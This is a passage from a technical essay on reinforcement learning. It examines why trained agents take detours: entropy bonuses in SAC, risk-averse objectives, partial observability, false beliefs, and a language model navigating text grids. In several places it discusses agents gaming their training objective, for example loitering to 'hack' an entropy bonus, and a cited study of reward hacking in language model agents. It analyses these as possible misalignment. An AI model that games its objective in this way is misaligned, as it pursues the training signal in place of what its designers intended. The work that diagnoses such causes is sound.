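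With $\alpha = 1$, the maximum-entropy policy does the opposite. In the good state the agent must stay within a range of width 0.2, so its soft value is about $1 + \ln 0.2$, or −0.61. In the bad state it can use the full range of width 2, for a soft value of $-1 + \ln 2$, or −0.31. After discounting at 0.99, the first choice is worth −0.603 if it leads to the good state and −0.304 if it leads to the bad one. The bad state's extra entropy of $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, outweighs the 2 it loses in reward. The preference reverses when $\alpha$ falls below $2/\ln 10$, or about 0.87.

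When Zhang and colleagues trained SAC on this problem, its policy settled in the middle of the range of actions that lead to the bad state. PPO, which they ran without an entropy bonus, learned to enter the good state. Making the SAC agent greedy would not help, because its most probable action also leads to the bad state.

More training would not help while $\alpha$ stays at 1. SAC is already close to the optimum of its maximum-entropy objective, and further training can only bring it closer. This differs from undertraining and failure to explore, where the agent has not yet found the best policy for its objective.

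Zhang and colleagues prove that the gap between the maximum-entropy optimum and the true optimum can be as wide as the environment allows. They take any environment with continuous actions, choose a state, and insert a new state before each of its possible successors. In each new state, one range of actions leads to the original successor and another ends the episode. Adjusting the widths of these ranges and the final reward can give the new state any soft value, so they can make the maximum-entropy policy in the chosen state follow any distribution over actions without changing its behaviour in the other original states. With suitable rewards for continuing, the truly optimal policy stays the same. If they do this at every state, the maximum-entropy optimum can match the worst policy in the original environment while the best achievable return is unchanged.

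The theorem shows that such environments exist, but not how common they are. For evidence that the problem arises in practice, Zhang and colleagues compared SAC and PPO on three simulated control tasks, with five seeds each: steering a fast vehicle along a curved track, flying a quadrotor along a straight path, and making a four-legged robot walk. SAC did worse than PPO on all three. SAC learned well in a simplified quadrotor task where the agent controlled only thrust and pitch, but failed when it had to control all four rotors separately.

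They also trained a second critic on the same data without the entropy term. When the vehicle was about to leave the track, the ordinary critic favoured a broad range of actions that took the vehicle further off course. The critic without entropy gave high values only to a small range of actions that steered it back, and PPO had learned to brake and steer in the same way.

To test whether entropy was responsible, they modified SAC to use the values without entropy wherever the two critics disagreed strongly. The average returns, with standard deviations, were:

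| Algorithm | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, $\alpha = 0.2$ | −2004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3484 ± 324 |
| SAC, $\alpha$ adjusted automatically | −1552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2572 ± 901 |
| SAC, entropy dropped where critics disagree | −1250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3285 ± 958 |

The clearest support comes from the quadrotor, where the modification roughly halved the losses and made the results much more consistent. The vehicle's average also improved, but the spread between runs is nearly as large as the improvement. Adjusting the temperature automatically helped the vehicle but hurt the quadrotor, perhaps because this method applies one temperature to every state, while these tasks need precision only at certain moments. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot has to hop forward, ordinary SAC already did well and the modification didn't improve the results.

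### Why designers add the bonus

Zhang and colleagues found that SAC did better than PPO on three tasks, including Hopper. In Hopper, the entropy term led the agent to lean forward riskily at a stage of training when steadier poses had higher estimated returns, and this risky movement later led to better hopping.

An earlier paper, *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (2019), suggested why randomness can help. Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues trained agents in a 5-by-5 grid with a smaller reward in one corner and a larger one in another. They calculated each update exactly, without sampling error, but about 25% of runs still ended at the smaller reward. With an entropy bonus that shrank during training, none did. The bonus had smoothed the optimisation problem, so agents could keep improving from policies where they would otherwise have got stuck.

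The benefit depended on the environment. In Hopper and a similar walking task, training with more random policies produced final returns two to eight times as high, measured with the randomness turned off. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the extra randomness made little difference to the final return.

Varied routes can also be useful in themselves. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, trained a robot arm to push a puck to a goal and then put an obstacle in the way. An agent trained without the bonus always used the same route and almost always hit the obstacle. The maximum-entropy agent had learned many routes, some of which still worked. In a peg-in-hole task, only the maximum-entropy agent still succeeded when the hole was moved 1.5 or 2 centimetres in the least favourable direction. Eysenbach and Levine also prove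 that maximum-entropy training protects against certain changes in the environment, but this protection is substantial only when $\alpha$ is fairly large, which is also when wandering is most likely to be worthwhile.

This robustness may be possible without rewarding future entropy. Yu and colleagues trained two agents to cross an open area and then added an L-shaped obstacle. SAC scored 9.46 on average, and a version that used entropy only in policy updates scored 9.68. The result comes from a single simple task, but it suggests that an agent can learn varied routes without an incentive to loiter.

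### Is this cause benign?

An agent that loiters for the bonus may have all the skill and information it needs. It is maximising its training objective, which differs from the reward its designers care about. In Langosco and colleagues' terms, its behavioural objective is not the intended one. Christiano's benign failures involve a system that cannot handle its situation. That hardly describes a robot that has found a stable way to prolong its episode. Yu and colleagues say the robot "hacks" the bonus.

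There is also a good case for calling the cause benign, because the designers wrote the entropy term and can measure and remove it. The term does not make the agent favour a particular object or place, so the agent has no hidden goal involving blue tiles that could reappear in a new level. The behaviour is also not goal misgeneralisation in the sense used for CoinRun, because it arises in the training environment and scores well on the training objective.

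The disagreement is about whether the intended objective is the task reward alone or everything the designers put into training. The entropy bonus is a benign explanation in the sense that it accounts for a detour without a hidden goal. It is closer to a wrong objective when a developer is choosing a remedy, because a larger network or a longer run at the same temperature will not fix the problem. The developer has to change what the agent is optimising.

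### Testing for an entropy effect

The most direct test is to lower $\alpha$ and continue training. In *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, Müller and Cayci (2024) prove that, with finitely many states and actions, the reward lost to the bonus shrinks roughly in proportion to $e^{-\Delta/\alpha}$, where $\Delta$ depends on how much worse the next-best actions are. A modest reduction in $\alpha$ can therefore have a large effect. In the charging-station example, halving $\alpha$ from 0.07 to 0.035 cuts the combined likelihood of the twelve-step tile routes from 74% to about 0.2% of the straight walk's likelihood.

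The prediction is different if the agent has a reason to visit the tile. Suppose the reward function mistakenly gives 0.5 for the first visit. The detour then yields 0.1 more reward than the straight walk, so lowering $\alpha$ makes the agent visit the tile more reliably.

If SAC is adjusting $\alpha$ automatically, it will undo a manual reduction, so the evaluator has to hold $\alpha$ fixed or lower the entropy target. It is also better to reduce $\alpha$ gradually from an existing checkpoint than to retrain from scratch with $\alpha$ near zero, because some of the retrained runs may end up with a smaller reward, as in Ahmed and colleagues' grid.

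A second test compares action values with and without the entropy term, as Zhang and colleagues did for the vehicle. *Mind Your Entropy* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds this separation into training, with one critic for future reward and another for future entropy. Its full algorithm matched or beat seven others on eight simulated control tasks, so separating the two need not reduce performance. If the entropy critic assigns a higher value to the detour and the reward critic assigns a higher value to the short route, the bonus is probably causing the detour.

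If the reward critic also favours the detour, the bonus may still have contributed indirectly, because that critic estimates the reward the agent will get under its current policy, including its random moves. Like Sarsa beside the cliff, it can give a short route a low value because the agent is likely to slip. Comparing the critics does not remove that randomness, but retraining at a lower temperature removes much of it.

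A third option is to train an agent with an algorithm that does not maximise entropy. PPO without a bonus is an obvious choice, but it differs from SAC in many other ways. SAC had consistently done worse than PPO in large parallel simulations of legged robots. *Bridging the Gap* (Sabatini, Li and Hutter, 2026) brought SAC level with PPO across seven robots by changing how it began exploring, how it handled episodes cut off by a time limit, and how quickly it passed rewards back to earlier steps, while keeping the entropy term in the objective. A gap between SAC and PPO is therefore weak evidence about entropy, and in Zhang and colleagues' experiments the modified version of SAC is more informative than the comparison with PPO.

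Yu and colleagues' version of SAC allows a closer comparison because it differs from ordinary SAC only in leaving entropy out of the value estimates. It still uses entropy in policy updates. On the walking task, it quickly stopped doing the splits while ordinary SAC was still struggling to recover. On four other locomotion tasks, the two versions performed almost identically, so an evaluator can't assume that an entropy bonus is distorting an agent's behaviour just because the training code contains one.

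## When is a longer route a sign of risk aversion?

A risk-neutral agent maximises its expected return, regardless of how widely returns vary. A risk-averse agent accepts a lower expected return, and sometimes a longer route, to protect against the worst outcomes. An evaluator who compares the two by expected return will find the risk-averse agent inefficient, even if it is doing exactly what its training objective rewards.

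Suppose a shortcut to the charging station returns 10 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1, while a detour over the blue tile always returns 7. The shortcut averages 8, so a risk-neutral agent takes it. A risk-averse agent may take either route, depending on how it measures risk.

### Two measures of risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes:

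$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha F_X^{-1}(u)\,du$$

Here $F_X^{-1}(u)$ is the level that the return $X$ is at or below with probability $u$. CVaR equals the mean return when $\alpha = 1$ and approaches the worst possible return as $\alpha$ approaches 0.

With $\alpha = 0.2$, half of the shortcut's worst outcomes are −10 and half are 10, so they average 0. The detour's worst outcomes are all 7, so the agent takes the detour. It would do the same at any $\alpha$ below two thirds.

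CVaR can also make an agent pass up very large gains. *Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested planning algorithms on a small game where a safe choice gives a reward of 2 and a treasure hunt gives 500 with probability 0.4 and −10 otherwise, an average of 194. The planners that maximised the mean failed to get the treasure in about 120 of 200 trials, while those that maximised the average of the worst quarter of outcomes chose the safe reward. Since a hunt fails 60% of the time, the worst quarter of its outcomes are all −10, and raising the prize to 5,000 would not change that choice.

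The expectile takes every outcome into account but gives shortfalls more weight than gains. It is the value $y$ at which the two balance:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[(y-X)_+] = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}[(X-y)_+]$$

The subscript means that negative differences count as 0. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the expectile is the mean. With $\alpha = 0.05$, a shortfall counts 19 times as much as a gain of the same size, and the shortcut's expectile is about −3.6. An agent using this measure prefers the detour at any $\alpha$ below about 0.39.

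An agent can apply either measure once to the whole return, which is static risk, or at every step, which is dynamic risk. Suppose a route crosses two noisy squares, each of which independently gives a reward of 5 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1. At $\alpha = 0.1$, dynamic CVaR is −5 for each square and −10 for the route. Static CVaR is −1 for the route, because both squares give −5 in only 1% of episodes. An agent trained on dynamic risk can therefore look far more cautious than its $\alpha$ suggests.

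An agent that optimises a static risk measure can look erratic. Its best move from a square may depend on how much reward it has already collected, so it may take different routes from the same place. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by including the reward so far in what the agent observes.

### Mazes with a noisy shortcut

Luo and Delage (2026), in *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR*, trained agents in a maze whose shortest path crosses a red square. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 10. The red square's reward also averages −1, but it varies between −20 and 20. The risk-neutral choice is to walk through the square, and the risk-averse choice is to take a longer path around it.

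Their second environment was a version of the cliff walk with three routes. Beside the cliff, each sideways move has a 20% chance of sending the agent over the edge, which carries a penalty of 100. One row further back, some moves have a 10% chance of sliding the agent towards the edge. The risk-neutral route runs along this middle row, so keeping one row from the edge is not a sign of risk aversion here. The risk-averse route is longer and avoids both hazards.

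Luo and Delage compared their expectile and CVaR methods with an existing expectile method based on PPO. At intervals during training, they sampled ten episodes and recorded the share that followed the risk-averse path. All three methods learned to take that path in both environments. The two new methods learned faster because they could reuse old experience, whereas the PPO method learned only from fresh episodes.

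Mead and colleagues used a similar maze in which the short route takes 6 steps and the safe one 14. The safe route lowers the average return by about 8 points but raises the average of the worst fifth of returns from about −38 to −4. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) points out that, in a maze of this kind, most moves along the risk-averse path are also the moves a risk-neutral agent would make from those squares. The two agents differ mainly at the start. After that first choice, a risk-averse agent may show no further inefficiency, whereas an agent that navigates badly should make mistakes elsewhere too.

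A risk-averse training objective does not guarantee a risk-averse route. In a harder maze with continuous positions, Mead and colleagues trained six agents with each method. With the standard CVaR method, none reached the goal. With a PPO version, two took the safe route, one took the risky route and three never reached the goal. With their own method, all six took the safe route.

The standard method for training risk-averse agents fails because it learns only from the worst episodes in each batch. With $\alpha = 0.05$, it uses the worst 5% and discards the rest, including most of the successes. Early in training, the worst episodes may all have the same return, which leaves the algorithm nothing to learn from. The resulting agent may look as if it lacks skill or dislikes the goal, when in fact its risk-averse objective made learning difficult.

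*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) also reports that the standard method failed in its maze. Mead and colleagues' method earned high returns in that maze but did not settle on the safe route in every run. Even if evaluators know that an agent was trained on CVaR, they still have to check whether it learned to be cautious.

Choosing a safe route is weak evidence of risk aversion if the routes' average returns are almost equal. In *Beyond Expectations*, Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) tuned a cliff environment so that the risky and safe strategies had similar average returns. They compared a standard agent with one trained to prefer less risky distributions of returns. The two agents' mean returns were 0.484 and 0.479, but the standard agent fell more often. With a gap this small, a risk-neutral agent could have settled on either route. The evidence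 for risk aversion is stronger when the agent gives up a substantial amount of average return, as it does on the 14-step route.

### Caution without a risk-averse objective

A risk-neutral agent will take the detour if the penalty for failure is large enough. In the charging-station example, the shortcut's mean reward falls below the detour's 7 once the penalty exceeds 20. With a penalty of 50, the shortcut averages 4 and the detour is the better route. Designers sometimes add such penalties to discourage risky behaviour, but Mead and colleagues note that the resulting risk aversion is hard to quantify.

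An agent may also be pessimistic about places it knows little about. An agent that has tried the shortcut twice and failed once may assign it a low value, although the true failure rate is 10%. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that this kind of uncertainty about the environment shrinks as the agent observes more transitions. The 10% risk of failure remains however much the agent learns.

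In practice, an agent's aversion to risk is hard to distinguish from its reaction to what it has not yet learned. In their work on dynamic risk, Luo and Delage found that very risk-averse settings hurt performance in the tasks that used neural networks. They suggest that the agents were also reacting to what they had not yet learned, and that this may have discouraged exploration.

Shahrooei and Baheri (2025), in *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, modified Sarsa to penalise actions whose estimated values differ from their latest targets. They describe the uncertainty they address as inherent in the environment, but estimates can also differ from their targets because the agent has little experience, so the penalty probably reflects both kinds of uncertainty. In the easiest version of their cliff task, the modified agent averaged about 22 failures, compared with 73 for Sarsa and 61 for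 Q-learning. Its caution was not inefficient, since it also had the highest average return, at 88 compared with 72 for Sarsa and 75 for Q-learning.

### Replacing the gamble with its mean

To test whether risk aversion explains the detour, an evaluator can make the shortcut always return its mean of 8 and continue training. A risk-averse agent should switch to the shortcut, because a certain 8 is better than the detour's certain 7. If the agent is instead risk-neutral and values the blue tile at 2, it should keep taking the detour, which is still worth 9 to it.

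A second copy of the agent can continue training with the gamble unchanged, starting many episodes on the shortcut. This shows whether the agent only needed more experience of it. The possible causes predict:

| Reason for the detour | Shortcut always pays its mean | More experience of the original shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse objective | Disappears | Stays |
| Pessimism about unfamiliar squares | Disappears as the shortcut becomes familiar | Disappears |
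| Very costly failure | Stays | Stays |
| Something valuable on the detour | Stays | Stays |

An evaluator can check for a failure that carries a very large penalty by using the reward function to calculate each route's average return. In the first test, the agent also has to try the altered shortcut, just as an agent that has learned to avoid a cliff has to revisit the edge.

The evaluator can also vary the spread of the shortcut's payoffs while keeping their mean at 8. Suppose the shortcut pays $8 + 2k$ with probability 0.9 and $8 - 18k$ with probability 0.1. The original gamble has $k = 1$, and $k = 0$ removes the risk. For an agent that maximises the average of its worst 20% of outcomes, the shortcut is worth $8 - 8k$, so the agent should switch to the shortcut when $k$ falls below $1/8$. At $k = 1/8$, the two payoffs are 8.25 and 5.75. An agent that values the tile at 2 should take the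 detour at every $k$.

The switching point also gives an estimate of the agent's risk aversion. If the agent switches at one eighth, the evaluator can infer an $\alpha$ of 0.2 and use it to predict the agent's choice in a different gamble. A correct prediction is much better evidence of risk aversion than a single change of route.

*Direct Policy Gradients* (2019) describes an experiment in a 5-by-5 grid where always going left returned exactly 0, and always going right returned 0 on average with a variance of 1. When the researchers set the algorithm to avoid risk, it put most of its probability on always going left.

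An agent can prefer less variable routes even if its designers did not choose a risk-averse objective. *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2022) shows that epsilon-greedy learning can produce this preference between actions with equal mean rewards, so the evaluator has to rule out exploration separately.

These tests need an environment in which the cautious route is easy to recognise. In their work on quantile gradients, Luo and Delage left out two simulated locomotion tasks because agents could earn high returns while wandering near the start, which made it unclear what risk-averse behaviour would look like.

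### Is caution a different objective?

Economists often describe a risk-averse agent as maximising expected utility, where utility measures how good each return is. If utility rises more slowly as returns grow, a gain adds less utility than an equal loss removes. A cautious agent can therefore look like a risk-neutral agent with a different reward.

Mead and colleagues prove a version of this for CVaR. They set a cap at the upper boundary of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of returns under the policy with the highest CVaR. If an agent counts every return above the cap as equal to it, and maximises the average, its policy will also have the highest possible CVaR. In the charging-station example, the cap is 7, so the shortcut is worth $0.9 \times 7 - 0.1 \times 10 = 5.3$ and the agent takes the detour.

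But the cap depends on the environment. Suppose both routes end with an extra reward of 20. The shortcut now returns 30 or 10, and the detour returns 27. An agent that still had a cap of 7 would be indifferent, because every outcome exceeds it. An agent that maximises CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ would still take the detour, which is worth 27 to it, compared with 20 for the shortcut. The two descriptions agree in the original environment but make different predictions in the new one. (That some reward function fits an agent's behaviour is weak evidence by itself, since one can be found for almost any behaviour.)

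If the designers wanted the highest expected return, there is a good case for calling the cautious agent misaligned, for the same reasons as an agent that loiters for an entropy bonus. The loss can be large when the agent repeats the task. Over 1,000 independent trips, the shortcut returns a total of 8,000, give or take about 200, while the detour returns 7,000. Even designers who dislike risk would probably prefer the shortcut, because the good and bad trips average out.

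The case against calling risk aversion misalignment is that the agent still prefers a higher return to a lower one when both are certain. It differs from its designers only in how it weighs uncertain outcomes. By contrast, an agent that values the blue tile at 2 will choose a certain return of 7 over a certain return of 8, which risk aversion cannot explain.

A risk-averse agent is therefore misaligned if its designers wanted it to maximise expected return, but risk aversion is a milder misalignment than a hidden attraction to tiles. The designers may also decide they prefer the cautious agent. A team that assigned −10 to a crash may realise, after seeing a few crashes, that the penalty was too small.

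## How does missing or mistaken information produce odd routes?

A risk-averse agent may take a detour even when it knows the odds on every route, but another agent may take the same detour because it doesn't know something the observer knows. It may be on its way to get that information, or it may be unable to tell where it is. It may also be mistaken about the environment and following a route that would be good if its beliefs were correct.

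### Belief states

An environment is partially observable if the agent's observations do not reveal its full state. The agent may see only nearby squares, for example, or be unable to see behind a door. To make the best use of what it does see, it needs a belief state, which assigns a probability to every state the environment could be in. When the agent takes action $a$ and receives observation $o$, its belief $b$ changes to

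$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s') \sum_s P(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s)$$

As before, $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$, and $O(o \mid s')$ is the probability of observing $o$ in $s'$. $\propto$ means the agent rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose an agent thinks a door is as likely to be open as shut, and then sees light under it. If light shows under 80% of open doors and 20% of shut ones, the agent's probability that the door is open rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

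Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, treat an action that changes only what the agent knows like any other action. Going to look at something is worthwhile if it improves later moves enough, so the agent needs no extra reward for curiosity. Most trained agents don't calculate beliefs explicitly. A network with memory can learn to behave as if it did, but a network without memory can act only on its latest observation.

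### A detour to read a sign

Suppose the charging station is behind one of two doors, with equal probability, and trying the wrong door first adds 10 steps. A sign shows which door is right, but the agent can read it only from the blue tile, and going there adds 4 steps. Guessing adds 5 steps on average, so the detour saves an average of 1 step. In half of the episodes the agent would have guessed correctly and the detour adds 4 steps, while in the other half it saves 6. An observer who already knows the right door sees a needless detour every time.

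The 5 steps that the agent would save if it learned the answer for free are the value of perfect information:

$$I = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\max_a Q(s,a)\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_s\big[Q(s,a)\big]$$

The first term is the average result if the agent learns the state before choosing, and the second is the result of the best single choice without that knowledge. If the agent believes that the left door is correct with probability $p$, the information is worth 10 steps times the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$. Reading the sign therefore reduces the average number of steps only if $p$ is between 0.4 and 0.6. An agent trained on levels where the station is behind the left door 70% of the time should ignore the sign and go left. At even odds, a sign that is sometimes wrong is still worth reading if it is right more than 90% of the time.

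An evaluator could test whether the agent reads the sign only for information by putting a light over the correct door, visible from the start, and continuing training. The detour should then disappear, unless the agent values the sign for its own sake. Without the further training, the agent wouldn't have learned what the light means and would keep reading the sign whatever its objective.

The evaluator can also change how many steps a mistake adds. If choosing the wrong door adds only 6 steps, guessing adds 3 on average, and an agent that reads the sign only for information should learn to skip it. A quicker check, which needs no training, is to make the sign name the wrong door in some episodes. If the agent visits the sign but its choice of door doesn't depend on what is written there, the information can't explain the visit.

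Sometimes the agent doesn't know which level it is in. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) describes a branching maze where the goal is at the far left in one level and at the far right in the other. The best policy visits both ends in turn. A deterministic policy without memory follows the same path every time, so it finds the goal in only one of the two levels and earns about half as much on average. An observer who knows the level could mistake the first policy's detour for a wasted trip when it visits the wrong end first, and could mistake the second policy's fixed path for a firm preference for one end of the maze.

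### Places that look alike

Perceptual aliasing occurs when different states produce the same observation. An agent without memory has to follow the same rule in all of them, even if they require different actions.

A standard textbook example is a corridor of three squares with an exit at the right-hand end. The agent can move left or right, but the effects of the two actions are swapped in the middle square. All three squares look the same to the agent. If it could tell them apart, it would leave in three steps by choosing right, left and right. A memoryless agent that always chooses right moves back and forth between the first two squares forever, and one that always chooses left never leaves the first square. The best memoryless policy chooses right with a probability of about 0.59 and takes 11.6 steps on average.

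When this policy is evaluated greedily, the agent always chooses right, the more probable action, and never gets out. With epsilon-greedy exploration at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an agent that prefers right gets out in about 44 steps on average. Something similar may have happened to Keshari's greedy agents in Miner, but those results don't show whether look-alike observations were responsible.

An agent that always takes the same action in states it cannot tell apart can lose an unlimited amount of reward. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, by Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, proves this with two states that look the same. In the first state, action A earns a reward of $R$ and moves the agent to the second. In the second, action B earns $R$ and moves it back. The wrong action loses $R$ and leaves the agent where it is. With $R = 1$ and $\gamma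 = 0.9$, an agent that can see the state earns a total discounted reward of 10, while an agent that always takes the same action earns at best −8. Choosing at random with equal probability at every step earns 0 on average. Alternating between A and B earns at least 8, but the agent has to remember its last action. All these differences grow in proportion to $R$.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning* gives a similar example of an office robot looking for a printer. Any deterministic policy that uses only the current observation takes infinitely many steps on average to find it. The best policy without memory therefore sometimes has to be random, so a trained agent may dither because it has no better option.

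*Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) shows that the amount of perceptual aliasing, where different states look alike to the agent, limits how much randomness the best memoryless policy needs, whatever the reward. Without aliasing, it needs none. To test whether aliasing is causing an agent to dither, an evaluator can add the agent's coordinates to its observations and continue training. Dithering caused by look-alike squares should disappear, but dithering caused by an entropy bonus should continue, because adding coordinates doesn't change the bonus.

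States that look the same to an agent can also distort its value estimates for states it can tell apart. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) presents a version of the tiger problem in which one door leads to a treasure and another to a tiger, but both rooms are dark and look the same from inside. An algorithm that updates each observation's value estimate from the estimate for the next observation gives both doors the same value. The agent then has no reason to prefer the treasure door, even though it can tell the doors apart and could always choose the treasure.

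Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an agent following a fixed rule can appear to choose at random if the observer sees only part of what the agent sees. If a trained agent's route changes between episodes that look identical on a recording, it is worth checking whether the recording includes everything the agent observed.

### A good route on a false map

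An agent may also be sure of something untrue. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a language model that had to get round a row of lava in a text grid. In one episode it went below the lava, moved right, miscounted its column and stepped up into the lava, for a penalty of 51. In another it moved up only after passing the last lava square, and reached the goal in ten steps. The fatal step would have been correct if the model had been in the column it thought it was in, so the step is not evidence that the model was attracted to lava.

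Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, can get the reward wrong in such cases. If the method assumes that the agent knows how the environment works, it has to attribute every mistake to the agent's reward. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, simulated a user in a grid world who acted almost optimally under false beliefs about the effects of each move. A standard method inferred the wrong rewards. A method that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than chance, but much worse than the paper's own two-stage method. The two-stage method first uses tasks with known rewards to find the beliefs that best explain the user's actions. It then holds those beliefs fixed and infers the rewards in new tasks.

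The first stage needs several tasks because, with only one, any action makes sense if the user believes it leads straight to the goal. An evaluator has the same problem with a single detour, since some false map will always explain it.

Reddy and colleagues also tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players acted as though the game ran more slowly than it did. When a program replaced their inputs with actions that had the effects they seemed to expect, they landed successfully more often and crashed less. This is evidence that the method inferred their beliefs correctly, but the program also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which may by itself have made the game easier.

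Inverse rational control, a related approach from neuroscience, infers both an agent's rewards and its beliefs from its behaviour. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) trains a family of agents, each optimal under different assumptions about the task, and finds the one that best explains the observed actions. The method recovered the true settings of a simulated agent. It relies on the observed agent being close to optimal under one of those sets of assumptions, which an undertrained agent may not be.

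Bayes' rule shows what kind of evidence can separate a false belief from an unintended goal. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a formula for inferring both from a series of actions. If the agent's belief $b$ stays the same throughout, it simplifies to

$$P(g, b \mid a_1, \dots, a_T) \propto P(g)\,P(b) \prod_{t} P(a_t \mid b, g)$$

where $g$ is the goal. Suppose one explanation is that the agent values the blue tile. Another is that it wants only the charging station but believes that a wall blocks the direct route, and the tile lies on the way round. If both explanations give the detour a probability of 0.9, a hundred detours leave their relative odds unchanged. The evaluator then moves the tile to the other side of the route. An agent that values the tile follows it with probability 0.9, say, and an agent with the false map goes that way with probability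 0.1. One episode now changes the odds by a factor of 9, and two independent episodes with the same result change them by a factor of 81.

### A language model in a visible grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for an inaccurate internal map in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The model navigated grids drawn as text. At each step it received the current grid, reasoned in writing and chose one of four moves.

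They first tried covering the grid with fog. The model could see up to three squares away, walls blocked its view, and squares it had seen stayed visible. It often retraced its steps for no reason, walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already found. More reasoning effort didn't help, and neither did including its earlier reasoning in the conversation. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model when they tested it, didn't walk into walls, but it also retraced its steps and headed for known dead ends. The smaller model's reasoning focused on its current position and almost never considered its past moves.

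Retracing steps can be reasonable when part of the grid is hidden. *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation Under Partial Observability* (2026) notes that a model exploring a whole grid has to backtrack deliberately to clear dead ends. But the models in the foggy grids headed for dead ends they had already seen. Missing information is a poor explanation for this, because the models had access to the revealed squares and the history of their moves.

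Arghal and colleagues therefore continued with fully visible grids, where they could calculate the best moves exactly. They used five sizes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and six wall densities, from open floor to mazes without loops. For each combination, they generated ten grids and ran the model ten times on each. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open floor to 66.6% in the mazes.

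They then reflected, rotated or transposed each grid, or swapped the start and the goal. These changes don't make the task harder, and none had a statistically significant effect on the model's performance. This is evidence against the model having a fixed preference for one direction. Such a preference can produce long routes. In the partly hidden grids of *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation Under Partial Observability*, an early bias towards going up led to much longer routes than committing to left or right.

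### The useless key

Another set of grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key.

The result resembles the surplus keys in Keys and Chests, but it could have several explanations. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competes with the instructions. The model could also have wrongly concluded that there was a door somewhere, which would make fetching the key sensible. The prompt explained locked doors, included an example with one, and stressed the instruction to pick up the key before trying to open the door.

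The 75% also describes only a small share of the model's moves, since fewer than 3% in these grids were non-optimal. It needs to be compared with the rate expected by chance. On open floor, if the key is in a different row and column from the agent, two of the four possible moves usually bring the agent closer to it, so about half of all random moves would head towards the key. Among non-optimal moves, the chance rate could be higher or lower, depending on where the key lay in relation to the goal.

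In another test, the grid had two equally short paths to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, whereas an agent with no preference between the paths would do so in about half. Bad navigation is a less likely explanation here because picking up the key added no steps. But the model might have preferred that path regardless of the key, and Arghal and colleagues don't report how often it took the same path in the matching grids without a key.

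Changing the prompt would help to separate these explanations. If the model fetches the key because it infers that there is a door, telling it that this grid has no doors should stop the behaviour. If the word "key" attracts it, the behaviour should continue after that change but stop when the prompt calls the object a pebble.

### Judging moves by the agent's own map

To estimate how the model represented the grid, Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small networks that use the model's internal activations to predict whether each square holds the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. The probes were right about 70% of the time, and 75.7% at best. They marked several neighbouring squares as the agent or the goal, though their top prediction was on average less than two squares from the true position. They were less reliable about walls.

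They then calculated the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the moves the model made. Among moves that were suboptimal on the true grid, an average of 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial fraction of the failures can be attributed to a poor internal map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The average gives equal weight to each of the five grid sizes and conceals a large difference between open and maze-like grids:

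| Wall density | Moves optimal on true grid | Moves optimal on decoded map | True errors that were optimal on decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 100.0% | 94.6% | none to explain |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

The decoded map explains least in the mazes, where the model made the largest share of errors. Some of its success is due to chance, and Arghal and colleagues give no baseline for this. On open floor, one or two of the four moves are optimal for any position of the goal, so a map with a randomly placed goal would justify between a quarter and a half of all moves. 88.4% is well above that range, but 37.4% is inside it.

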